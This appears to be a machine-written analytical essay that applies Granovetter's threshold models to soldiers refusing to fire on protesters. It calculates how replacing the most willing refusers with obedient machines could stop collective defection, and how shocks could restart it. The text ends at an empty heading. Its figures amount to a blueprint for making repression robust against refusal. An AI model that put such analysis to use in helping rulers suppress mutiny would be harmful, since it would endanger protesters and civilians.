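# Removing the Lowest-Threshold Actors from Threshold Models of Collective Defection

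## Refusal thresholds and the question automation raises

In a threshold model of collective behaviour, people decide whether to join an act partly based on how many others have already joined. The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave the idea its best-known form in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), which uses riots as its main example and discusses other uses such as strikes, voting and migration. The small number of people willing to join first or early can determine whether anyone else joins.

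Soldiers and police ordered to use force against a crowd face this kind of choice. They can obey or refuse, and both the danger of refusing and the good it does depend on how many colleagues also refuse. If machines replaced the few people most willing to refuse first, the others might never refuse.

### Why a ruler needs many people to comply

*Repressive agent defections* (2019), a formal model of the relation between leaders and their forces, starts from the premise that a leader needs agents to do the repressing and that those agents can shirk. The philosopher David Hume had made a similar observation long before, writing that a Roman emperor might drive his subjects like brute beasts, but had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion". Arendt (1969), in *Reflections on Violence*, applied the point to modern states. Governments have always had overwhelmingly better weapons than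 the people they rule, but the advantage lasts only while soldiers and police are willing to use them. Arendt allowed for one possible exception, an army of robot soldiers that would remove the human factor completely. An army in which machines hold only a few of the posts is a different and less obvious case.

Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer (2018), in *Mass Protests and the Military*, collected forty episodes from 1946 to 2014 in which largely peaceful protesters demanded a ruler's departure and the ruler needed the army because the police were not enough. The army used large-scale violence against the protesters in 19 episodes, declined to do so in 15, and took power itself in six. The ruler was gone within a year in 13 of the 15 cases where the army declined, but also fell in 12 of the 19 where it used violence. Obedient troops seem to improve a ruler's chances of staying in power without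 guaranteeing it, and even this comparison probably overstates how much obedience helps, since an army has more reason to abandon a ruler who is already losing power.

### What refusal looks like

Refusal means not carrying out an order to use force, and it takes several forms. The mildest is shirking, which Gates, Dahl and Nygård (2016), in *Standing Idly by during the Revolution*, describe as standing idly by, as when a patrol arrives late or a soldier fires over people's heads. Open disobedience is openly refusing the order, such as when a whole army stays in its barracks. Deserters leave the force, while soldiers who change sides leave and join the opposition. Kingma Neu (2021) adds a form open mainly to senior officers, demanding that the dictator step down.

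Dworschak (2020), in *Jumping on the Bandwagon*, uses "defection" only when soldiers leave the state's forces and openly rebel against the state, while Gates and colleagues also count desertion and shirking. In this wider sense, defection and refusal are the same thing. Coups differ from both because the officers behind them want to hold power themselves and have to plan for it in a way that a reluctant soldier does not.

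Dworschak notes that one person can desert, whereas a mutiny requires soldiers to coordinate. Forms of refusal also differ in how visible they are, which matters for anything that spreads by example. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025) found in *Disaggregating Defection* that shirking, open criticism of the regime and withdrawal of support for it are more likely when a campaign is nonviolent, while desertion and side-switching are more likely when it is violent. So soldiers who face an unarmed crowd may well choose a kind of refusal that the next platoon cannot see. Granovetter discussed the general problem as "pluralistic ignorance", in which enough people may have acted to bring in others, but the others do not know it and so do not act.

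### Why one soldier's choice depends on the rest

OpenGlobalRights' *Following orders* puts the reader in the position of a soldier whose unit has orders to fire on protesters. If the soldier thinks the order is wrong but is the only one to refuse, the regime probably survives and the soldier may be next in front of the firing squad. If the soldier is the only one to fire, the regime may fall and the soldier could stand trial under its successor. Even a soldier with no moral objection might therefore refuse, expecting the others to refuse too.

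*Collective Action and Constraints on Repression at the Endgame*, the formal paper behind this thought experiment, calls the situation a coordination game, in which each player does best by matching the others. This applies once dissent has grown strong enough to threaten the regime. Before then, obeying is presumably safe whatever one's colleagues do.

Each soldier's decision to refuse depends on what others do, partly because of the risk of punishment. Leduc (2026) studies a similar effect among protesters, where the threat of punishment stops deterring people once the movement is large enough to offer "safety in numbers". Applying this to soldiers is an analogy, but a natural one, because a commander can punish one refuser far more easily than a battalion. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *When Militaries Turn Against Authoritarians* (2025), an account of research by the sociologist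 Jean-Baptiste Gallopin, describes soldiers facing this choice as searching for clues, often scant and sometimes false, about what their peers intend, because being the outlier could be personally disastrous.

The other part is that refusal achieves more when more soldiers refuse. If one soldier in fifty holds fire, people in the crowd die anyway, but if forty do, the order has probably failed. Soldiers may also end up fighting each other. *Staying Quartered* (Pion-Berlin, Esparza and Grisham, 2014) compares seven armies that disobeyed orders to suppress uprisings with three that obeyed, and argues that officers inclined to obey hesitate when another faction has resolved to resist, because they fear such clashes.

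None of this applies to soldiers who would always refuse or always fire, whatever others do. Granovetter conceded that a threshold model is of little interest where nearly everyone is one of these two types. In such a force, removing one refuser removes only that person's refusal. The worry about automation applies only if a good number of soldiers fall in between and act according to what they see others do.

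### A squad of five

In a hypothetical example, five soldiers, Adams, Baker, Clark, Davis and Evans, are ordered to fire. Each has a **threshold**, the number or share of others who must be refusing before that soldier refuses. Adams's threshold is 0, Baker's is 1, Clark's is 2, Davis's is 3 and Evans's is 4.

Adams, whose threshold is zero, refuses although nobody else has. Such a person is an **instigator**. Baker needed to see one refusal, so Baker refuses next. Two refusals are enough for Clark, and so on to Evans. This is a **cascade**, a chain in which each refusal satisfies the thresholds of further people. All five refuse, although four of them would have fired if left to decide alone.

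The **threshold distribution**, F(x), is the share of the force whose threshold is x or less. In this squad, F(0) is 20%, because only Adams has a threshold of zero. F(1) is 40%, F(2) is 60%, F(3) is 80% and F(4) is 100%. When nobody has refused yet, F(0) gives the share who will refuse anyway, one soldier in five. Once that soldier refuses, F(1) gives two in five. The cascade continues as long as F gives a larger share than is already refusing.

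Granovetter's threshold is the point at which the benefits of acting begin to exceed the costs for a particular person. It is not a measure of political opinion, since Adams may be ready to refuse because of hatred for the regime, a cousin in the crowd, or the lack of a career to lose. Granovetter insisted that thresholds depend on the situation and are not fixed traits, so Adams might refuse to shoot at students even if nobody else refused, yet go along with everybody else in firing tear gas.

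### Dismissal, targeted replacement, random replacement

A ruler who fears this squad could dismiss Adams, replace Adams with a machine that always obeys, or replace a randomly chosen member with the same machine. These three options have different results.

| Change to the squad | How many refuse | What remains to carry out the order |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 5 | Nobody |
| Dismiss Adams | 0 | Four soldiers |
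| Machine in Adams's post | 0 | Four soldiers and a machine |
| Machine in a random post | 0 to 4, on average 2 | On average two soldiers and a machine |

Dismissing Adams stops the cascade because Baker, who needs to see one refusal, now sees none. But the squad is one short, and whoever fills the vacancy might be another instigator like Adams. A machine in the post keeps the squad at full strength and cannot be an instigator, assuming that it cannot refuse, which is a separate matter. **Targeted replacement** means giving machines the posts of the share q of the force with the lowest thresholds.

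**Random replacement** puts the same number of machines in posts chosen without regard to thresholds. If a machine is in Adams's post, nobody refuses. If it is in Baker's, only Adams refuses. A machine in Clark's post leaves two refusers, in Davis's three and in Evans's four. The average is two, so a randomly placed machine prevents three of the five refusals on average, including the one at its own post, while a machine placed in Adams's post prevents all five.

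Rulers have long worked on the same problem by other means. According to OpenGlobalRights, authoritarian leaders organise their forces so that soldiers do not come to expect disobedience from one another. Saddam Hussein kept several layers of security forces, and Bashar al-Assad built a housing complex for officers in a Damascus suburb, which helped control what information reached them. Targeted replacement also requires knowing who the low-threshold people are. Granovetter pointed out that thresholds are difficult to measure with confidence before people act. A soldier with a threshold of zero also has good reason to hide it.

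The squad example also overstates how fragile collective refusal is. Its thresholds rise in even steps with only one person at each, so removing anyone stops refusal from spreading to those with higher thresholds. A squad with a spare instigator could lose one and still refuse.

### Do the machines count as colleagues?

Suppose the thresholds are now shares of the squad. Adams and Baker are both instigators, Clark will refuse once 25% of the squad is refusing, Davis at 50% and Evans at 75%. If the ruler does nothing, all five refuse. If the ruler dismisses Adams, Baker is one refuser in a squad of four, or 25%, so Clark joins, then Davis, then Evans, and all four remaining members refuse.

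If a machine takes Adams's post instead, Clark sees Baker refusing, two soldiers who have not yet acted, and the machine firing. The outcome now depends only on whether Clark counts the machine as part of the group. If Clark regards it as a colleague who obeyed, one in five (20%) is refusing, which is below Clark's threshold, and the cascade ends with Baker. If Clark counts only people, one in four is refusing, and all four soldiers end up refusing.

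The ambiguity arises only when people's thresholds are shares of the group rather than fixed numbers. A soldier who will refuse only after seeing two others refuse has the same threshold however many machines are nearby.

Granovetter allowed some people to count for more than others, but did not consider machines. In one example, a bystander gives friends twice the weight of strangers, so a crowd in which 48 of 100 people have joined a riot looks to that bystander like one in which 52.5% have. The same weighting can be applied to a machine. If Clark gives the machine a weight w between 0 and 1, the share refusing appears to Clark to be 1/(4 + w), which falls from 25% when the machine counts for nothing to 20% when it counts as a full colleague. The weight real soldiers would give a machine is an open empirical question.

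Whether the machine counts toward Clark's threshold may depend on why Clark watches the others. A soldier afraid of standing out will probably look at the people, because they can share the blame. For a soldier who asks whether refusing will save anyone, the machine counts in full even if it doesn't feel like a comrade, because its bullets still reach the crowd. In that case the machine could even raise Clark's threshold by making refusal more futile. But it could also lower the threshold of some soldiers, who might find it more repugnant to fire alongside a machine than alongside friends. Granovetter similarly observed that the arrival of a large police contingent makes rioting riskier but, for some people, more attractive.

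### The question, and what bears on it

Can automating a small part of a force prevent collective refusal long before machines could do the whole job? If real forces behave like the squad of five, a ruler would need only a few machines in the right posts, not Arendt's robot army. If they don't, because other people step in as instigators or the machines end up in the wrong posts, automating 5% of a force might remove little more than 5% of the potential refusals.

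Threshold models can show what follows from a given distribution of thresholds, and simulations and game theory can test whether the result holds when people behave erratically or think ahead. Evidence about the distribution itself has to come from experiments on obedience, historical cases in which some soldiers refused before others, and surveys of what soldiers say they would do. Records of actual deployments help show which soldiers the machines replace.

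Threshold models fit armies imperfectly. Granovetter's applications range from birth control in Korean villages to people leaving a dull lecture, and include neither armies nor machines. The simplest version assumes equals who can all see each other, whereas soldiers have superiors. An analysis from the Belfer Center concludes that the chain of command leaves subordinates much less freedom than their commanders to act on their own preferences, and Croissant and colleagues treat an army's defection as a decision of the institution, distinct from desertions by individuals. If they are right, the group whose thresholds matter might be a few dozen senior officers, and machines in the ranks would replace none of them. Such machines could still matter indirectly, because a general who withholds an order for fear of splitting the army would have less reason to hold back if part of the army could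 not defect.

Threshold models have also had little direct testing. Granovetter reported one attempt, by David Dozier, on the spread of family planning in 23 Korean villages. Dozier estimated women's thresholds from their circumstances in 18 villages and used the estimates to predict the outcome in the other five. The threshold method predicted the outcome better than ordinary statistical methods only when those circumstances explained more than about half of the variation in thresholds. Granovetter also warned that some of the data came from too late in the process for their use to count as prediction. Dozier had ten years of monthly records of who adopted family planning and when, but no comparable record exists for an army that has never been ordered to fire on a crowd.

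## Theory: Granovetter's crowd of one hundred

Granovetter's best-known example works like the squad of five, but with a hundred people milling around in a square where a riot is possible. Their thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0, the instigator, breaks a window, and the riot grows by one person at a time until all 100 have joined.

### Changing one person

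Granovetter then swaps the person with threshold 1 for someone with threshold 2. The instigator still breaks the window, but everyone else now needs to see at least two rioters, so the riot ends with one rioter. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51.

Granovetter replaces this person, but deleting them gives the same result. One person in the remaining crowd of 99 riots, and nobody else joins because everyone else needs at least two rioters. This is true whether thresholds are numbers or percentages, since one rioter in 99 is 1.01% of the crowd and the next person needs 2%. Removing the instigator instead leaves no rioters, just as dismissing Adams did in the squad. Replacing either person with a machine that never joins would have the same effect as removing them.

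The average threshold is a poor predictor of what a crowd will do. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, imagine a group in which everybody has a threshold of one. Their average threshold is far lower than that of Granovetter's hundred, yet nobody acts, because each person is waiting for somebody else to begin. An army like this would look completely loyal until one instigator refused, and then everyone would refuse.

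Instigators alone are not enough either. Harris and Topaz (2026), in *Institutional Harm Through Threshold Cascades*, compare two groups of ten people with an average threshold of 4.5. In the first, thresholds run evenly from 0 to 9, and the single instigator is enough to get all ten to act. In the second, five people have a threshold of 0 and five have a threshold of 9, so only the five instigators act, because the rest need to see nine others act first. The second group is also much harder to disrupt. Removing one of its instigators reduces participation by one, whereas removing the only instigator from the first group means nobody acts.

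### The rule and the diagram

Granovetter's rule for working out the result in any crowd is

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

where r(t) is the share of the crowd rioting at step t, and F is the threshold distribution. In the crowd with thresholds 0 to 99, F(0) is 1%, F(1%) is 2%, F(2%) is 3%, and the riot gains one person per step. After the swap, F(0) is still 1% but F(1%) is also 1%, so the share stays where it is. In this simple version nobody who has joined ever leaves. The share therefore cannot fall, and the process always settles at some level where F(r) = r, which Granovetter calls the equilibrium.

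A graph also shows the equilibrium. The horizontal axis shows the share rioting now, and the vertical axis shows F, the share who will riot at the next step. A 45-degree diagonal marks the points where the two are equal. Wherever the curve of F lies above this line, more people are willing to riot than are rioting, so the riot grows. Its growth follows a staircase that runs up from the current share to the curve, across to the diagonal, up to the curve again, and so on, until it ends where the curve first crosses the diagonal from above.

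Only crossings from above are stable. *Threshold Models* (2009), a teaching chapter, illustrates this with ten people, one of whom will never take part while the others have thresholds of 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 and 8. In this version, people can drop out again. If five people are expected to take part, seven will want to, then eight, then nine, where it stops. If three are expected, only two will want to, then one, then nobody. Four is a balancing point, but one person more or less tips the group away from it. The group has no instigator, so it does nothing if it starts from zero, although it could sustain a protest of nine.

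The **slack** is the smallest gap between F(x) and x at the lower end of the curve, where a cascade is most likely to stall. In Granovetter's evenly spaced crowd, the gap is one person everywhere. For example, if ten people are rioting, eleven have thresholds of ten or less.

### Thresholds on a bell curve

Evenly spaced thresholds are unusual, and Granovetter also tried a normal distribution (a bell curve), which one might expect where nothing in particular distorts people's preferences. The crowd again has 100 people, and the average threshold is 25. Anyone with a threshold below zero counts as an instigator, and anyone with a threshold above 100 never joins. Granovetter kept the average fixed and varied the standard deviation, which measures how widely the thresholds spread around it.

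As the standard deviation rises, the final number of rioters grows slowly to about six. At a standard deviation of about 12.2 it jumps to nearly 100, and then it gradually declines. Applying the rule to a few values gives these results:

| Standard deviation | Instigators | Final number of rioters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 12 | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| 12.2 | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| 12.3 | 2.1 | Almost 100 |
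| 50 | 31 | 90 |

(The results include fractions of people because the calculation assumes that the crowd follows the bell curve exactly.) The outcome declines at the end because a very wide spread also creates people who will never join. As the spread grows without limit, the crowd approaches an even split between instigators and people who never join, so the outcome approaches 50.

The jump comes from the shape of the curve. With a small standard deviation, F starts just above the diagonal because there are a few instigators, but it rises slowly and soon crosses below the diagonal, where the riot stops. F then climbs steeply through the range where most people's thresholds lie, crosses back above the diagonal, and meets it again near 100. This high equilibrium exists even when the standard deviation is small, but the riot never gets far enough to reach it.

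Widening the spread puts more people at the low end and lifts that part of the curve. The dip below the diagonal becomes shallower, and the crossings on either side of it move towards each other. At the critical standard deviation they merge into a single point of tangency, where the curve just touches the line at about six rioters. With any wider spread, the curve stays above the line there, and the riot grows until nearly everyone has joined.

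This happens even though the number of people with thresholds of six or less rises by only about 0.15 between standard deviations of 12.2 and 12.3. Granovetter could find no sociological explanation for such a large effect, and thought observers would never connect it with a change this small.

Directly varying the number of instigators produces the same kind of jump. In *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population*, Ishikawa and Fontanari (2026) consider a very large population in which some people are instigators and everyone else's thresholds form a symmetrical hump around 50%. If 10% are instigators, participation stalls at about 17%. If one in nine (about 11%) are, it stalls at 25%, and with any more than that everyone joins. Turning enough instigators into ordinary members to lower their share from 12% to 10% would therefore cut participation from 100% to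 about 17%.

### Crowds drawn at random

Real crowds and military units do not match any curve exactly. Granovetter imagined a large city where 1% of people have a threshold of 0%, 1% have a threshold of 1%, and so on up to 99%. Each crowd is a random sample of 100 residents. If a crowd had exactly the city's mixture, everyone in it would riot, but a random sample may have two people at one threshold and nobody at the next.

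The chance of a crowd with no instigator is 0.99^100, or 0.37, and in that case nobody riots. The chance of a crowd with exactly one instigator and nobody with a threshold of 1% is 0.14, and in that case only the instigator riots. So about half of all crowds end with one rioter or none, although they all come from the same city.

Full riots are very rare. Fontanari (2026), in *Large Deviations and Critical Scaling in the Finite-Population Granovetter Threshold Model*, uses a formula that also solves an old puzzle about parking cars along a street. For a crowd of n people with evenly spread thresholds, the chance that every step of the cascade finds someone willing to take it is

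(n + 1)ⁿ⁻¹ / nⁿ

which is about 2.7% for 100 people and 0.27% for 1,000. Guaranteeing that somebody starts doesn't help much. If one person is certain to act and the thresholds of the other 99 are random, about 12 people take part on average. The share shrinks as the crowd grows, to little more than 1% in a crowd of 10,000.

Chance also makes the jump less sharp in the bell-curve crowd. When Macy and Evtushenko drew random crowds of 100 at Granovetter's critical point, with an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2, the riot reached nearly everyone in 25% of them and failed in the rest. The people in these crowds followed their thresholds exactly, an assumption the study later relaxes. Larger groups are more predictable because, according to Ishikawa and Fontanari, the range of conditions in which either outcome is possible narrows with the square root of the group's size.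 A force a hundred times larger would therefore have a range about a tenth as wide.

Repeated incidents also make a large riot more likely. Granovetter used this to explain why American cities with larger Black populations had more riots in the 1960s, even though conditions in the cities seemed to make little difference. Larger communities had more incidents that could set off a riot. If each incident has a 10% chance of becoming a large riot, a city with one incident has a 90% chance of avoiding one, and a city with ten incidents has a 35% chance. The same arithmetic would apply to ten separate army units that receive the same order. If each has a 10% chance of refusing as a body, the chance that at least one refuses is 65%. A single refusal is a problem only if the ruler needs all ten units.

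### Reading people from outcomes

Granovetter himself concluded that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". Newspapers would describe the crowd of 100 rioters as radicals. After the swap, they would report that a troublemaker had broken a window in front of "a group of solid citizens", even though 99 of the 100 people are the same in both crowds.

Soldiers who fired on a crowd might have refused if one more colleague had, and most of those who mutinied may have been willing to fire until others refused. A ruler who replaced a few people with machines and then saw no refusals would not know whether the machines had prevented a mutiny or whether there had never been any danger of one, and neither would historians.

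### Nobody to spare

In the crowd with thresholds 0 to 99, as in the squad of five, a gap anywhere would stop the riot, not just a gap among the people most willing to act. Macy and Evtushenko give the exact condition for a cascade to reach everyone: at every level, the number of people whose threshold is at or below that level must be greater than the level itself. In the evenly spaced crowd, it is greater by exactly one at every level. If the person with threshold 50 is removed, the riot stops at 50 people, because the next person needs to see 51. If the missing person is chosen at random, the riot is equally likely to stop at any level, and on average about half the crowd joins.

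So the example mainly shows that the outcome is fragile. Granovetter's simulations also showed this. When people gave more weight to their friends' actions, this crowd usually ended up with a single rioter, even with nobody removed. Macy and Evtushenko consider evenly spread thresholds empirically implausible, and according to *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping* (2019), the model as a whole has served mainly as an illustration. No one has shown that soldiers' thresholds follow either of the distribution shapes Granovetter tried.

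Low thresholds have some special importance even in the evenly spaced crowd. A gap at threshold 1 reduces the riot from 100 people to 1, while a gap at 50 reduces it to 50. An instigator also adds one to the count at every later stage, whereas someone with a threshold of 50 helps only once 50 people have joined. If the crowd had two instigators and nobody with a threshold of 99, it could lose any one member and everyone left would still riot. A second person with a threshold of 50 would not protect against a gap at 20.

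The bell-curve crowd is better evidence that the low end matters. With a standard deviation of 12.5, just past the jump, the slack is about 0.4 of a person. Removing any one of the roughly nine people with thresholds of eight or less would stop the riot before it reached ten people, so the instigators are not uniquely important even here. Removing someone with a threshold of 20 would shrink the riot by little more than that one person. With a standard deviation of 15, the slack is about four people, and removing any single person would hardly matter.

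## Theory: cutting off the low end of the threshold distribution

Granovetter's examples involve removing or replacing a single person. A ruler who buys machines will usually replace more than one soldier, and the effect depends on how many and which soldiers the machines replace. The formulas and figures below are new calculations that apply Granovetter's rule to this case, not published results. They assume that everyone can see everyone else, that the machines are in place before the order comes and never refuse, and that the remaining soldiers keep their original thresholds. The first calculations express thresholds as shares of the whole force, including machines.

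### Three places to put the machines

If machines take over a share q of the posts, the threshold distribution F(x) changes as follows.

| Whose posts the machines take | Share who will refuse once x are refusing |
|---|---|
| People with the lowest thresholds (targeted replacement) | max(F(x) − q, 0) |
| People chosen at random (random replacement) | (1 − q)F(x) |
| People with the highest thresholds | min(F(x), 1 − q) |

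Under targeted replacement, machines replace people with thresholds of x or less, so that group shrinks by q, or disappears if it was smaller than q. Under random replacement, every group loses the same proportion of its members. If machines replace the people least willing to defect, the low end doesn't change, and the only effect is to cap defection at 1 − q of the force, the share that is still human.

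Granovetter's crowd with thresholds 0 to 99 shows the difference. Treat it as a force of 100 soldiers, and let machines take ten posts.

| Posts taken | Soldiers who refuse | Who carries out the order |
|---|---|---|
| Ten lowest thresholds | 0 | 90 soldiers and 10 machines |
| Ten at random | About 8 on average | About 82 soldiers and 10 machines |
| Ten highest thresholds | 90 | 10 machines |

If the ten soldiers with the lowest thresholds are replaced, nobody refuses, because the most willing soldier left needs to see ten refusals first. Replacing the ten with the highest thresholds lets the cascade run through thresholds 0 to 89 as before. If the ten are chosen at random, the cascade stops at the first missing threshold, so the number of refusers equals the lowest threshold among the soldiers replaced. That number averages 101/11 − 1, or about 8.2. The formula (1 − q)F(x), which leaves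 out random variation, gives 9. In one random draw in ten, the instigator is among those replaced and nobody refuses.

Careful targeting gains the ruler little here, since random placement already prevents more than nine-tenths of the refusals. In the evenly spaced crowd, a single gap at any level stops the cascade, and at least one of ten randomly placed gaps will probably fall near the bottom. A force in which the cascade can continue past some gaps would better test whether targeting matters.

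*A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping* presents a model that comes close to the random case. It divides a population into A people who certainly act, C people who act if enough others do, and a remainder who never act. The number acting at the next step is A + C·F(R), where R is the number acting now. Random replacement multiplies both A and C by 1 − q and moves the difference into the remainder, while targeted replacement first replaces people who are certain to act. The study also simulated people who watch only their neighbours in a network. When 56% of them were open to acting and each needed to see just over 20% of their neighbours act, a large cascade required about 5% of the population to be certain to act. That requirement rose slightly when more people never acted.

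### A force with some slack

In a very large force whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25% and a standard deviation of 15%, about 4.8% are instigators. Once they refuse, the share with thresholds low enough to refuse rises to 8.9%, then to 14%, 23%, 46%, 92% and finally 100%.

The next table shows the share of the whole force that ends up refusing after machines take some of the posts.

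| Share of posts taken by machines | Lowest thresholds | Random | Highest thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| 5% | 0% | 95% | 95% |
| 35% | 0% | 65% | 65% |
| 40% | 0% | 7% | 60% |

Targeted replacement stops the cascade once q passes about 4.1%. Random replacement stops it only at about 37%, which takes about nine times as many machines. Replacing the soldiers least willing to refuse never stops it, and every remaining soldier refuses.

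The 4.1% figure is the gap between the curve and the diagonal where the cascade is closest to stalling. At that point, 4.0% of the force is refusing and only 8.1% have thresholds of 4.0% or less. Targeted replacement lowers the curve there by the full q, so once q exceeds 4.1%, the curve meets the diagonal and the cascade stops. Random replacement lowers the curve in proportion to its height, which is still small at that point. If machines take 10% of all posts at random, the 8.1% falls by only 0.8 points. Random replacement must reach 37% before the curve and the diagonal meet, and they meet a little further along, where 15.5% of the original force had thresholds of 9.7% or less.

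As in the narrower bell curve, the instigators are not uniquely important. A ruler could stall the cascade by replacing any combination of just over half of the most willing 8.1%. For example, if machines replace the 4.5% with the lowest thresholds, instigators still make up about 0.3% of the force, but refusal stops at about 0.9%.

The targeting does not have to be accurate, although mistakes greatly increase the number of machines needed. If half the machines take the posts of the people with the lowest thresholds and the other half go to random posts, the cascade stalls when machines hold about 8% of the force. If only a fifth are well placed, it stalls at about 16.5%, which is still far below 37%.

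Replacing fewer people than the slack slows the cascade. At each step, refusal grows by the gap between the curve and the diagonal, so a narrow gap means slow growth. Without machines, this force goes from no refusals to nearly universal refusal in about seven steps. With machines in the 4% of posts with the lowest thresholds, it takes more than forty steps, most of them near the narrowest part of the gap. Commanders could use that time to arrest people. In simulations of protest under repression, Siegel (2011), in *When Does Repression Work?*, found that the outcome depends on how quickly the authorities remove participants compared with how quickly others respond to them. Very fast removal even reduced the total number of people removed, because the early participants were gone before they had influenced anyone. Replacing those participants with machines beforehand is the extreme case of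 fast removal.

These figures assume a very large force. *Exact Scaling Theory of Social Tipping Phenomena in Finite Populations* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2026) tracks the same gap between curve and diagonal in finite groups, where chance differences in membership widen or narrow it. Where the gap is narrowest for this bell curve, it typically shifts by about 2.7 percentage points in a unit of 100, 0.9 points in a force of 1,000 and 0.3 points in a force of 10,000. A slack of 4.1 points is therefore fairly dependable in a force of 1,000, where a ruler would need to replace 41 people, give or take about nine. A unit of 100 could easily have twice that slack or almost none.

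### Restarting a stalled cascade

Putting machines in the lowest-threshold posts stops refusal from starting, but most of the remaining soldiers would still refuse if enough others did. With machines in the lowest 5% of posts, the bell-curve force has two stable outcomes. It remains at the one where nobody refuses, but if all the human soldiers refused together, every one of them would have reason to continue.

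A **one-off shock** is an event that briefly lifts the number refusing, after which everyone follows their own threshold again. To restart the cascade, the shock has to lift refusal above the balancing point where the curve crosses the diagonal from below, as *Slightly generalized Generalized Contagion* (2017) illustrates for Granovetter's model. For the bell-curve force under targeted replacement, the crossing lies where F(x) − x = q, which gives these shock sizes:

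| Machines in the lowest posts | Share of the force that must refuse, briefly, to restart the cascade |
|---|---|
| 5% | About 8% |
| 10% | About 15% |
| 20% | About 22% |

For example, suppose machines hold 10% of the posts and an outrage leads 14% of the force to refuse for a day. In the original force, 23.2% had thresholds of 14% or less, but machines have replaced people in that group who made up 10% of the force. Only 13.2% therefore refuse the next day, fewer than the day before, and refusal fades away. Had 16% refused on the first day, 17.4% would have refused on the next, and more after that. A false report of refusals might have the same effect as real ones, since people act on what they believe their colleagues are doing.

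Random replacement can leave a force in a similar position to replacing the lowest-threshold actors, but it takes many more machines. With machines in a random 40% of posts, refusal stalls at about 7%, and a shock that lifts it to a little over 14% restarts it. About the same shock is needed when machines replace the 10% of actors with the lowest thresholds.

Once machines have replaced more than about 46% of this force, starting with the soldiers with the lowest thresholds, the curve lies below the diagonal everywhere and no shock can start a lasting refusal. Even if every human soldier refused on the same day, some would see too few others refusing and go back to obeying, which would lead others to do the same until nobody was refusing.

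The evenly spaced crowd reaches this state with far fewer machines. With machines in its ten lowest-threshold posts, a shock of any size fades. For example, 50 refusals satisfy the thresholds of only 41 people, those 41 refusals satisfy the thresholds of 32, and the number falls through 23, 14 and 5 to zero.

Persuading some soldiers to refuse permanently, whatever others do, can also restart the cascade, but the result depends heavily on which soldiers are persuaded. In the evenly spaced crowd, persuading the most willing people left, those with thresholds of 10, 11, 12 and so on, never brings in anyone else. After s of them are persuaded, there are s refusals and the next person's threshold is 10 + s, so the crowd is always ten refusals short. Persuading ten random people works a little better and leads to about 17 refusals on average. Persuading the ten most resistant people leads all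 90 humans to refuse, because their ten refusals meet the threshold of the person at 10, whose refusal then meets the threshold of the person at 11, and so on.

The bell-curve force with 5% machines shows the same pattern. Restarting it by persuading the next most willing people would take about 8% of the force, as many as the one-off shock, but only about 1% if the people were chosen at random. Someone with a threshold of 2% would have joined before the narrow point anyway, so persuading them to start early adds nothing there. Persuading someone who would otherwise have waited for half the force adds one person to the count at the narrow point, where it is too low.

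Efferson, Vogt and Fehr (2020), in *The promise and the peril of using social influence to reverse harmful traditions*, proved a general version of this for campaigns that persuade some people directly and hope that others will follow. Their example is parents deciding whether to abandon female genital cutting. If everyone a campaign targets changes their mind, targeting random people brings in at least as many others as targeting the most amenable, and targeting the most resistant brings in at least as many as targeting random people. By the same logic, a ruler who replaces people with machines does most to prevent a cascade by replacing those most willing to defect, and least by replacing those most resistant.

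Targeting resistant people is difficult in practice because they are hard to persuade. When Efferson and colleagues assumed that such people were less likely to respond to the campaign, targeting them lost much of its advantage. When people mixed mainly with others who shared their views, targeting a random sample did best. Random targeting also doesn't require knowing anyone's threshold.

Harris and Topaz instead asked when an institution can contain any shock up to a given size. Their model concerns harmful conduct spreading through an institution and assumes that nobody who starts will stop, but the same mathematics applies to refusal. Only the first step needs checking, because if no group of k people can push anyone else over their threshold, no cascade begins. In a fully visible force where everyone counts equally, this means the lowest remaining threshold must be above k. The evenly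 spaced crowd with its lowest ten replaced can therefore withstand any nine people refusing permanently, but not every group of ten, which agrees with the calculation above.

### If soldiers ignore the machines

So far, a machine that fires has counted as a colleague who obeyed. Macy and Evtushenko point out that thresholds expressed as percentages imply that people who have not acted exert an influence of their own, for example through the disapproval of a majority. If machines have no such influence, as when Clark counted only people in the squad of five, targeted replacement turns F(x) into

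(F(x) − q) / (1 − q)

where x is now the share of human soldiers refusing, and the result is zero if F(x) is below q. (Soldiers whose thresholds are fixed numbers still follow the earlier formula.)

Leaving the machines out of the count hardly changes how many are needed to stall the cascade. In the bell-curve force, the limit rises only from 4.1% to 4.2%, because removing a few machines from the count barely alters anyone's percentages. But the cascade becomes easier to restart. The shock needed falls from about 8% of the whole force to about 7% when machines fill the lowest 5% of posts, from about 15% to about 12% when they fill the lowest 10%, and from about 22% to about 16% when they fill the lowest 20%. The difference grows with the number of machines because each refusal becomes a larger share of the people who are left.

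Measuring refusals as a share of the humans alone also changes whether universal refusal can last. In the evenly spaced crowd with ten machines, 90 refusals are only 90% of the whole force, so the soldiers with thresholds above 90% go back to obeying and refusal collapses. Among humans alone, 90 out of 90 is 100%, which meets every soldier's threshold. Refusal then holds if at least 81 of the 90 are refusing and collapses if 80 or fewer are. The machines would still prevent refusal from starting, but they would no longer undo it once every human had joined.

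Random replacement loses much more of its effect when soldiers ignore machines. It reduces the number of willing people and the number of humans by the same proportion, so the willing share of humans is (1 − q)F(x) divided by 1 − q, which is still F(x). In a large force with percentage thresholds, random replacement would then have no effect on the remaining soldiers, whether machines held 10% or 60% of the posts. The 37% limit depends entirely on soldiers treating obedient machines as obedient colleagues.

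*Non-Disruptive Tactics of Suppression Are Superior in Countering Terrorism, Insurgency, and Financial Panics* (Siegel, 2011) reports a related result from simulations of 1,000 people. Removing participants was nearly always less effective than making everyone a little less willing to take part. One reason was that removal shrinks the population, so each remaining participant counts for more, much as Baker's refusal did after the ruler dismissed Adams.

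### Stalling a cascade and doing without soldiers

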